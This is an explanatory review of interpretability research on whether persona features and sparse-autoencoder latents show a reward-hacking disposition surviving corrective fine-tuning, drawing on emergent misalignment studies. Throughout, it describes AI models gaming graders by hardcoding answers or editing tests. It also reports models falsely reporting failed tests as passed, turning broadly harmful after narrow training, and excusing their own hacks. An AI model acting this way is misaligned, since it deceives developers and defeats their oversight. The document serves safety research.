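# Persona features as signs of a remaining reward-hacking disposition after corrective fine-tuning

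## Reward hacking, retraining and persona features

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. It is easiest to see in language models that learn to write code through reinforcement learning. In this training, the model makes many attempts, a grader scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the grader is usually a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code on a few inputs and compare the output with the right answer.

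Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the *n*th prime number, and the tests check only the first, fifth and tenth primes. An honest solution computes the primes. The model could instead hardcode the three tested answers (2, 11 and 29), which fails for every other input, or rewrite the tests so that they always pass. Either hack earns the full reward, so training strengthens whichever one the model finds first. The developer notices, repairs the grader and trains the model on honest solutions until it no longer cheats on a fresh set of problems. The developer now wants to know whether the tendency to cheat is gone or has only stopped showing on problems like these.

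*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as obtaining the reward without learning the behaviour the reward function was meant to encourage. Its examples for coding models are modifying unit tests, skipping them and hard-coding the answers. It also notes that several developers train their leading models by reinforcement learning on programming problems, where flawed grading can reward these hacks.

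### Stopping a behaviour and removing a disposition

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on much less data. Corrective fine-tuning aims to stop a behaviour that earlier training produced. The developer may have the model imitate honest solutions, run reinforcement learning again with a stricter grader, or train on ordinary helpful conversations that have nothing to do with code. The discussion below refers to three versions of the model: the original model, before it learned to hack; the hacking model; and the retrained model, after corrective fine-tuning.

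Each form of correction trains the model to do better on the corrective data. Any change in its behavior on prompts unlike those data is a side effect, sometimes a welcome one, that the developer can discover only by testing.

The difference between a behaviour and a disposition matters because a model can have a tendency to hack that doesn't show in ordinary tests. A behaviour is something the model does, which we can measure by counting hacks over a set of tasks. A disposition is a tendency to do something under suitable conditions. To take the standard example, the glass vase in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. According to the same entry, philosophers usually describe a disposition by its stimulus conditions and its characteristic manifestations. For a hacking disposition, the manifestation is the hack, and the stimulus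 conditions are anything that gives the model an opportunity or incentive to hack, such as a test file it can edit or a problem too hard to solve honestly in the time available.

*Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, a paper on how to define dispositions, discusses masking, in which an agent or mechanism stops a disposition from manifesting but leaves its causal basis unchanged. For example, a vase in thick packing survives a fall but is still fragile. Corrective fine-tuning might mask a model's disposition to reward hack in the same way, or it might change the causal basis. In both cases, the model would produce no hacks on the developer's problems.

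The same paper separates masking from a case in which an object acquires the causal basis of a disposition only in response to the stimulus. Similarly, many capable models would presumably start hacking if a developer rewarded them for it over thousands of new attempts, but that hacking would come from the new training and would not by itself show that the retrained model already had the disposition.

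The causal basis of a language model's disposition must be in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody knows how to read a disposition directly from the weights. The idea that part of this basis might take the form of a character, with a measurable trace inside the model, draws heavily on an experiment on insecure code.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The users in these examples had not asked for vulnerable code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice,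 none of which was in the training data.

Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese press summary of the team's later article in *Nature*, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also reports that the model gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues gave the name emergent misalignment to broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They found it in several models, though *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) says it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba Cloud.

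Neither of two control datasets produced broad misalignment in the original tests. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, called educational-insecure, kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

The educational control rules out the simplest explanation, that vulnerable code by itself makes a model misaligned. The code was identical in both conditions, but the answers implied different things about the assistant that wrote them. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational data did no harm because the assistant's conduct can be explained without malice. It is harder to explain without malice why an assistant would slip a security hole into an unsuspecting user's work. They also noticed that the insecure-code models were more misaligned when the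 questions came in a coding context, so the effect depended partly on the prompt from the start.

The insecure-code models imitated written examples and had no grader or score to exploit, so none of this is reward hacking. Both insecure-code models and reward-hacking models hand over code that fails the user while appearing to comply, but this resemblance is an analogy that needs checking on models that learned to hack.

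Still, the result gave researchers a reason to look for characters. Wang and colleagues describe a mismatch between the concept in the training, "writing insecure code", and the concept in the outcome, "being generally evil", since the first does not obviously lead to the second. A character who does both would connect them. Before any fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it by or about people, including liars and villains. Representing what kind of person is speaking helps the model predict what a villain says next. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code could then reduce the model's error with little change to the model, by making such a character more active, and the character's other habits would appear too. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) recommends asking of any training task, "What sort of person would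 excel at the task we're training on", and how that person would behave elsewhere.

This is a hypothesis about mechanism, and according to Nature Asia, how the behaviour spreads from task to task is still unexplained. The hypothesis can be tested, because if characters are involved, the model should have persona features. These are directions in its internal activity associated with a consistent type of character. The best known is the "toxic persona" latent that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

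### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. In the notation of *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), if $x_i$ is the list after layer $i$, then

$$x_i = h_i(x_{i-1}),$$

where $h_i$ stands for the computation in that layer. Each layer works out adjustments, partly from the tokens that came earlier, and adds them to the list it received. The running total is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

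A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each point as it processes a prompt. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same prompt produces somewhat different activations in the original, hacking and retrained models. Comparing a model's internal features before and after training is called model diffing.

A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and *d* is in the thousands for a large model. Much research on the internals of models assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so that an activation further along the "sarcasm" direction represents more sarcasm. This assumption has been useful but remains unproven. The following paragraphs describe two ways to find such directions and one way to test what they do.

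### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simpler network that breaks each activation into a small number of components drawn from a very large stock. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic version. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

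Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned numbers, $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The entries of $z$ are the SAE latents. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i w_i$$

The second form shows why each latent has a direction. The vector $w_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder table, and $z_i$ is how much of it goes into the reconstruction. A latent is "more active" in one model than in another when its $z_i$ is larger, typically averaged over many tokens.

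Training the SAE minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large totals in $z$, which pushes most latents to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly and removes the second term, which also shrinks all the active values.

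Researchers don't tell the SAE which concepts to find. They name a latent afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active, and the name can mislead. Gao and colleagues warn of an "illusion" of interpretability. Their example is a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation covering every use of "stop" scored well on an automated test, although it was far too broad. A label like "toxic persona" could be inaccurate in the same way.

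An SAE also doesn't capture everything in a model's activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions of an SAE that had 16 million latents, the model's predictions worsened to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The missing part may include information relevant to reward hacking, which would then not appear in any latent.

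### Persona vectors

A persona vector starts from the other end, with a trait that somebody has already named. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes the method for traits such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a propensity to make up information. *PERSONA* (2026), which reuses the procedure, spells out the steps. A strong language model takes a description of the trait and writes five pairs of opposing instructions, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes forty questions, half for finding the vector and half for checking it, and a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction while the researchers record its activations. The persona vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference of two means:

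$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

$D^+$ is the set of responses that show the trait, and $D^-$ is the set of responses that do not. $h_\ell(x)$ now stands for the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of response $x$.

Methods for computing these vectors vary, so two vectors with the same trait name may not be the same. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps only pairs in which the answer showing the trait scores at least 50 and the other answer scores below 50. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) uses the activation at the final token of each prompt instead of an average over a response. The subtraction also keeps anything else that separates the two sets of responses, such as tone or length, so the choice of prompts matters a good deal.

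To read a persona vector, researchers project an activation $h$ onto it, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction:

$$p = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A case in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose the trait-showing responses have a mean activation of (4, 5) and the others a mean of (1, 1). The persona vector is then $v = (3, 4)$, with length 5. Now give the same prompt to the three versions of the coding model, with invented activations:

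| Model | Activation $h$ | Calculation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5) | (3 + 2) / 5 | 1.0 |
| Hacking | (3, 2) | (9 + 8) / 5 | 3.4 |
| Retrained | (5, −2.5) | (15 − 10) / 5 | 1.0 |

The projection onto $v$ rises when the model learns to hack and returns exactly to its old value after retraining. But the retrained model's activation is 5 units from the original, further away than the hacking model's, because it has moved at right angles to $v$, which does not change the projection. With thousands of dimensions, there are far more directions at right angles to $v$ than with two.

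### Steering

A projection can only show that a direction is correlated with a behaviour. To test whether the direction affects the behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while it generates text.

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one away from it. In the example above, steering the original model with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves its activation from (1, 0.5) to (2.5, 2.5) and its projection from 1.0 to 3.5, about the level of the hacking model. The procedure for an SAE latent is the same, with the decoder direction $w_i$ in place of $v$. If steering towards the direction brings out the behaviour in the original model, and steering away from it suppresses the behaviour in the hacking model, that is good evidence that the direction has some causal influence.

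It is harder to tell how much a persona feature influences the model in normal operation, because steering may push the activations to values they would never otherwise reach. OpenAI reports that steering strong enough to produce misaligned answers sometimes makes responses incoherent or cuts them short, and the researchers compare the method to a "blunt instrument". A drop in hacking under steering means little if the model can also no longer write working code.

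### What a reading can say about a disposition

After corrective fine-tuning stops the coding model's reward hacking, its developer can use these tools to ask what happened to the persona features linked to misaligned or rule-breaking characters. The developer can also ask what could be learned from the level of those features about the model's remaining tendency to hack.

Persona features give only indirect evidence of whether a reward-hacking disposition remains after retraining. They are measured from activations on prompts that somebody chose, whereas a disposition concerns what the model would do under conditions that may not have come up yet. A model might hard-code test answers out of a narrow habit with no villainous character behind it, in which case its persona features could look normal while the habit survives. A feature might also stay high for reasons unrelated to hacking. Wang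 and colleagues describe their understanding of how latents relate to behaviour as limited, and they studied models whose misbehaviour was already known and easy to provoke, which makes those models easier to assess than a retrained model that passes its tests.

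## What fading, dormant or active features would imply

If a persona feature returns to normal after corrective fine-tuning, that is reassuring only if the hacking depended on the feature. Whether it did depends on why training raised the feature, and researchers disagree about that. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as contested, with explanations based on a persona, the intent implied by the training data, or the training process itself. Each explanation rests on a different mix of models and datasets, which makes them hard to compare. Most of the evidence also comes from models trained on bad advice or insecure code, so it applies to reward hacking only by analogy.

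### The persona explanation

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out the persona explanation at length. Pre-training, the initial text-prediction stage, teaches a model to imitate many characters. Post-training, the later stage that turns it into a chatbot, refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in a conversation. Each new training example then counts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. In the strictest version of the idea, fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule:

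$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(D \mid c)\,P(c)$$

Here $c$ is a character and $D$ is the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding model starts with 99% of its weight on an honest engineer and 1% on a cheat. The engineer would hard-code a test answer in 1 task out of 100, and the cheat in 90 out of 100. One hard-coded answer in the training data raises the cheat's share to about 48%, and a second raises it to about 99%. Real training shifts the shares in the same direction, but in much smaller steps. The rule also fits the educational-insecure control, since an honest engineer is about as likely as a villain to write vulnerable code on request.

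Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version too strong, because post-trained models contain a few features that their pre-trained versions lack. They also warn that features inherited from pre-training may be the easiest to interpret, which would make personas look more important than they are. This matters for the toxic persona latent because Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on GPT-4o's pre-training data, so the SAE might not detect a hacking mechanism that reinforcement learning built from scratch.

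Wang and colleagues base one argument for the persona explanation on a reinforcement learning experiment. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in narrow domains such as car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned. A written example carries a lot of information about its author, but a reward is only a single number, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The grader rewarded bad answers by design, so the model was not exploiting a flaw in it.

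Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the character before any bad training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and one as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences from four unrelated domains, one of them code, overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. Nadaf then computed the first update that training on insecure code would make. That update pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the first update from the same code framed as educational, as the persona explanation predicts.

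The gap was small, though, at about 7% of the push the two updates shared. An update on harmless chat also pushed slightly harder than the one on insecure code. Nadaf concludes that fine-tuning draws on a character that already exists, alongside a broad drift that the paper measures but doesn't explain. Blocking the persona directions throughout training prevented broad misalignment in this model, which is stronger evidence for the character than the first update is.

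Other work supports parts of the explanation. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on answers written in an evil character. These models became far more misaligned than models trained on merely incorrect advice, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. This shows that a character can spread from one topic to others, but it is less clear that training on bad advice or hard-coded test answers gives a model a character that nobody wrote into the data.

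Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced persona features back to web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. This may be because the model learns about the Assistant from a villainous answer in a chat, but only about the villain from a story.

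### Accounts that need no persona

A model could instead learn to hack as a narrow habit, such as copying the expected answers whenever the tests are visible and the problem is hard. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, show that a model can learn to misbehave within the training domain alone if researchers add a KL divergence loss, which penalizes output probabilities that move far from a reference. But the general solution, misbehaving across domains, fitted the training data better and was more robust to perturbations, which helps explain why ordinary fine-tuning produces it.

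This is evidence against narrow habits in emergent misalignment. It is weaker evidence in a developer's reinforcement learning, where hackable tasks are usually mixed with many others, and a model that acted like a villain everywhere would probably lose reward on the other tasks.

Direct evidence also links reward hacking to a representation of tasks going badly, with no villain persona involved. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which mentioned hacking. They took the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of story as a "task badness" direction. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding problems with contradictory tests, which no honest solution could pass. Over the ten turns before the model tampered with a test, the projection of its activations onto this direction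 rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of their size. The projection hardly rose in runs without cheating.

Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction cut cheating on one problem from 97% to 39%, and adding it raised cheating on another from 41% to 87%. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but the model then reported failed tests as passed. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, task badness didn't distinguish runs that cheated from runs that failed honestly.

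At least in Qwen, one cause of hacking is a task going badly, which could happen to any character. A developer who monitored only features for villains could miss this cause. The experiment doesn't rule out that character also matters, since some characters might be more tempted than others to hack when a task goes badly.

A persona feature can also rise through spillover. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, an arrangement known as superposition. Suppose hack training shifts the activations by $\delta$ along a "hard-code the answer" direction that makes an angle $\theta$ with a persona vector. The projection onto the persona vector then changes by

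$$\Delta p = \delta \cos\theta.$$

With a shift of 1 and a cosine of 0.3, the persona reading rises by 0.3 even though no character is involved. Nadaf cites a 2026 paper by Minegishi and colleagues that approaches emergent misalignment through this geometry. Spillover also makes steering harder to interpret, because steering along the persona vector also moves the model along the hard-coding direction. Steering could therefore change how much the model hacks even if no character was involved in the hacking.

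*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts had moderate to high overlap. Either spillover or a character that the model uses everywhere would produce this overlap, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

Costa and Vicente propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. They had four models answer a morality questionnaire while playing various roles. After training on insecure code, the models' consistency within a role fell by 65% on average, a much larger drop than after training on secure code. If hack training did similar damage, a persona direction found in the original model might no longer represent the same character in the hacking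 model. Comparing the feature's level across the two models would then be misleading.

### Different characters for different contexts

The persona explanation so far assumes a single Assistant, which training makes better or worse. The essay *RL creates split personas* argues that long reinforcement learning splits the Assistant into different characters. A hackable task causes a general update, roughly "hacking is OK", and a conditional update, "hacking is OK in scenarios like this". Training on other tasks cancels much of the general update, because hacking isn't rewarded there, but leaves part of the conditional update. The model ends up with a well-behaved character for most conversations and a different one for certain situations, such as very hard coding tasks. The essay presents this as a framing and reports no new experiments.

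Su and colleagues draw a related distinction between "character", the lasting disposition that training leaves behind, and "persona", what appears in a given conversation. A model can therefore have a bad character whose persona stays inactive under most prompts. On either view, corrective fine-tuning on ordinary tasks might never affect the disposition to hack.

The character that hacks also doesn't have to be malicious. Marks and colleagues describe a model that has learned two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a lying version of Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user although neither character lies, so the activation of a dishonesty feature might stay low.

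Reward hacking could work the same way, through a character who sincerely believes that editing the tests is allowed. *RL creates split personas* quotes an Anthropic report on a hacking incident that comes close to this. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation.

One commenter on the essay prefers to think of hacking as an addiction, a set of behaviours that can override the rest of the persona. This is closer to the view that hacking is a narrow habit. Another commenter cites Anthropic's August risk report, in which training Claude Opus 4.8 on a wide range of production hacks made it strongly reward-seeking without emergent misalignment. If so, heavy reward hacking doesn't always give a model a generally bad character.

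### The retention ratio

To compare outcomes after correction, we need to know how much of the feature's rise has survived. The retention ratio measures this from the feature's average level in the three versions of the model:

$$R = \frac{\text{retrained} - \text{original}}{\text{hacking} - \text{original}}$$

$R = 0$ means that the feature has returned to its level in the original model, and $R = 1$ means that correction did not lower it at all. The developer computes $R$ separately on ordinary prompts, such as new coding problems, and on trigger prompts, which resemble the tasks on which the model learned to hack. In the invented example below, the feature's level on both sets of prompts is 0.02 in the original model and 0.30 in the hacking model.

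| Outcome | Retrained level, ordinary prompts | Retrained level, trigger prompts | $R$, ordinary | $R$, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Dormant | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Active | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

For the dormant feature on trigger prompts, the calculation is (0.25 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.82. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would get 0 for both the fading and the dormant feature and could not tell them apart.

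The ratio $R$ is reliable only if hack training raised the feature by a clear margin. If the feature had measured 0.04 in the hacking model instead of 0.30, an error of 0.01 in the retrained model's measurement would change $R$ by 0.5. If the feature never rose, $R$ has no meaning, and the feature's level after correction is little evidence about the hack.

An average can also hide a rare response. Suppose the feature's value is 0.30 on one ordinary prompt in a hundred and 0.02 on the rest. The mean is 0.0228 and $R$ is 0.01, which looks like fading. Averages over time cause a similar problem. In the Qwen experiments, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that 73% of the runs without cheating reached, at some point, the level of task badness at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run was more informative than the level. Persona features may not behave like this, but it would be sensible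 to check individual prompts and turns before relying on one number.

### How to read a faded feature

A faded feature may mean that correction removed the disposition. Under the persona explanation, honest solutions are evidence for an honest-engineer persona, so training on enough of them should reverse the effect of the hacked ones. This interpretation is more plausible if the feature is low even on prompts that closely resemble the old hackable tasks.

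The worrying possibility is that the model never needed the persona to hack. The ratio can be computed only if the feature rose during hack training, but the feature could have risen through spillover or alongside a narrow hacking habit. Correction might then lower the feature and leave the habit in place. For instance, the developer might retrain the model on friendly conversations, which favour a pleasant character and contain no tests to cheat on.

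Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent more active in a model trained to hack, even though that model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. This shows that the feature can rise with hacking, but not that the hacking depended on it. In Nadaf's bad-advice models, removing the persona directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. The rest may have had another cause, although Nadaf notes that the intervention might have been too weak.

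### How to read a dormant feature

The split-persona account predicts a dormant feature. The worrying reading is that correction only taught the model where not to hack. If all the honest examples come from one kind of task, the rule "be honest on tasks like these" fits them as well as "be honest". Dubiński and colleagues produced models like this in trigger experiments on emergent misalignment.

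A more innocent explanation may be that the retrained model learned to notice suspicious material in the trigger prompts, such as an editable test file or a note about how the grader works. The ratio subtracts the original model's reading on the same prompts, which removes any reaction the model had from the start but not one it learned during correction.

Counting hacks on the trigger prompts also helps. If the model hacks there, the disposition remains and the feature adds little to what the developer already knows. A feature at 0.25 with no hacks is harder to interpret. The model could be detecting an opportunity to hack and not acting on it, or it could be close to hacking and need a slightly stronger cue. Strengthening the cue in steps, for example by making the problem harder or the test file easier to edit, would help distinguish these possibilities.

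### How to read an active feature

A persona feature that stays highly active on ordinary prompts looks like the clearest warning. The character is still present, and correction may only have stopped it from hacking on the tasks the developer checked.

A feature can represent a bad character without making the model act like one. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. It can therefore be activated by a fictional villain's words as well as by the model's own bad conduct. Similarly, a model that has learned to recognise hacks in order to refuse them might show raised activation without being disposed to hack. Most ordinary prompts contain no bad character to recognise, so this explanation would apply to them only if correction had taught the model to consider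 possible cheats whenever it writes code.

A model that recognises a hack may still use it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning had led Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to hack, the model still correctly identified the mechanisms as reward hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking. A developer should therefore not accept the harmless explanation just because the model can explain what is wrong with hard-coding.

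The developer can check whether the feature is high while the model reads the task or while it writes its own solution. High activation during writing is harder to explain as recognition. The developer can also steer the feature down. If the model then accepts more hacks, the feature was helping it refuse them.

### Putting numbers on the inference

Since each reading has an innocent and a worrying explanation, the evidence can only shift the odds. Let $D$ mean that the hacking disposition remains and $Q$ that the feature is quiet, with $R$ near zero on ordinary prompts. The numbers here are invented. Before looking at the feature, the developer gives $D$ a probability of 50%. If the disposition remains, the feature is quiet with probability 0.4, because the hack may not use the persona or the prompts may not bring it out. If the disposition is gone, the feature is quiet with probability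 0.9, and the other 0.1 allows for harmless reasons for a raised feature. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(D \mid Q) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.20}{0.65} \approx 0.31.$$

A quiet feature lowers the probability of a remaining disposition from 50% to about 31%, while a raised feature increases it to about 86% (0.30 / 0.35). With these numbers, a raised feature is much stronger evidence that the disposition remains than a quiet feature is that it is gone, because the feature is often quiet when the disposition remains but seldom raised when it has been removed.

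The result depends on the two likelihoods, which the developer can try to improve:

- **Testing trigger prompts.** If the feature is quiet on well-chosen triggers too, a remaining disposition becomes harder to square with the evidence. Lowering 0.4 to 0.15 brings the posterior down to about 14%.
- **Training against the feature.** If the corrective training penalised the feature directly, it may be quiet whether or not the disposition remains. Raising 0.4 to 0.85 gives a posterior of about 49%, so the reading is nearly worthless. Nadaf cites a blocking experiment in which misalignment returned despite a penalty of this kind.
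- **Training the model to spot hacks.** This makes a raised feature more likely in a harmless model. If its probability goes from 0.1 to 0.4, a raised feature supports a remaining disposition at only 60%, and a quiet one lowers the probability only to 40%.
- **Showing that the hack used the feature.** If steering the feature down in the hacking model had no effect on its hacking, the two likelihoods should be closer together. If steering stopped the hacking and left the model's coding ability intact, they should be further apart.

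Two inactive features with these likelihoods would lower the posterior to about 16% if they were independent. Persona features are not independent, so reading more of them helps less than this calculation suggests. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their main misalignment latents were much more similar than those of random latents, so a hack that bypasses one of these latents may well bypass the others.

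No one has measured these likelihoods for reward hacking. To estimate them, researchers would need many retrained models, some with a remaining disposition to reward hack and some without, and a way to tell the two groups apart that doesn't rely on the feature.

### Does fast relearning reveal a disposition?

One such test might be to let the model hack again during training and measure how quickly it relearns. Suppose the original model needed 500 updates to start hacking reliably and the retrained model needs 50. Something from the first round of training has survived, but it could be a skill rather than a disposition. The model may still be able to find the test file and make edits that the grader accepts, but have no tendency to do so until it is rewarded for hacking again.

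It is unclear how far post-training creates new skills. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another study they cite, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. If the original model already knew how to reward-hack, newly acquired skill can explain less of the faster relearning.

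How quickly a model relearns to hack also depends on the kind of retraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the researchers supply examples of hacks, so a model can relearn quickly even if it would never have hacked unprompted. Reinforcement learning can only reward hacks that the model produces itself. A model that hacks once in 1,000 attempts will need 1,000 attempts on average to produce its first hack, while one that hacks once in 10 million will need 10 million. The speed of relearning under reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on how often the model still hacks after corrective fine-tuning, which is close to what we mean by a disposition.

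Relearning experiments can easily mislead, as work on emergent misalignment shows. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples initially seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely an effect of answer length. When answer lengths were matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. These models learned from bad examples and had no reward to hack, so the result is mainly a warning about uncontrolled differences in training data.

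A better experiment would add a comparison model that has the skill without the disposition. Researchers could train a copy of the original model to write hacks only when a user openly asks for them, as the educational-insecure data did with vulnerable code. They would then train this model and the retrained one on the same hackable tasks. If both start hacking equally fast, skill is enough to explain the speed. If the retrained model is much faster, that points to a disposition, especially if it already hacks more often in its first attempts, before any new reward has changed its weights.

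## Which persona features rise in misaligned models

To use the retention ratio, a developer has to know which features rose when the model learned to misbehave. Researchers have worked this out in most detail for models fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. None of those models was reward hacking, so the features that rose in them are only candidates for the ones that rise in a reward-hacking model.

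### Model diffing in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) first produced misaligned models. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, then wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from a single field made it broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money to a user who needed cash quickly.

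The researchers measured misalignment by asking each model 44 questions from Betley and colleagues. More than a fifth of the questions concern health, and others concern political beliefs or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A grading model rated how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and answers rated 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. If an answer was incoherent, the researchers sampled another.

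Their SAE had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token. It learned from activations in the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which had been through pre-training only, because the researchers expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form at that stage. They then kept the SAE fixed and applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues narrowed the 2.1 million latents down as follows:

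1. Run both models on the 44 questions and average each latent's activation over all the tokens, leaving out the system message. The change in latent $i$ is
$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{original}}.$$
2. Average $\Delta_i$ over nine misaligned models, eight of them trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. Rank the latents by this average and keep the top 1,000. A latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.
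3. Steer the original GPT-4o towards each of the 1,000 latents, with a push 0.4 times the typical size of an activation in that layer. Keep the 40 that produce the most misaligned answers.
4. Try strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 on each of the 40, and use the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. Keep the ten latents that produce the most misalignment.
5. Steer the misaligned models away from these ten latents and check that misalignment falls, as it did.

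The steering tests changed which latents were selected. Nine latents rose more than latent #10, but none of them is among the final ten, and one of the final ten ranked only 573rd. A developer who watched only the latents that changed most would therefore have missed most of those that strongly affect behaviour.

| Latent | Label | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
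| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical bad advice encouraging reckless or unethical schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Reported speech with a sarcastic tone |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic question-and-answer exchanges |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
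| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narrative text of mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down how serious something is |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective first-person prose and dialogue |

### What the toxic and sarcastic latents represent

One of the passages that most strongly activates the toxic persona latent is a wartime transcript in which two servicemen joke about firing on mansions. In ordinary chat data, the latent is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

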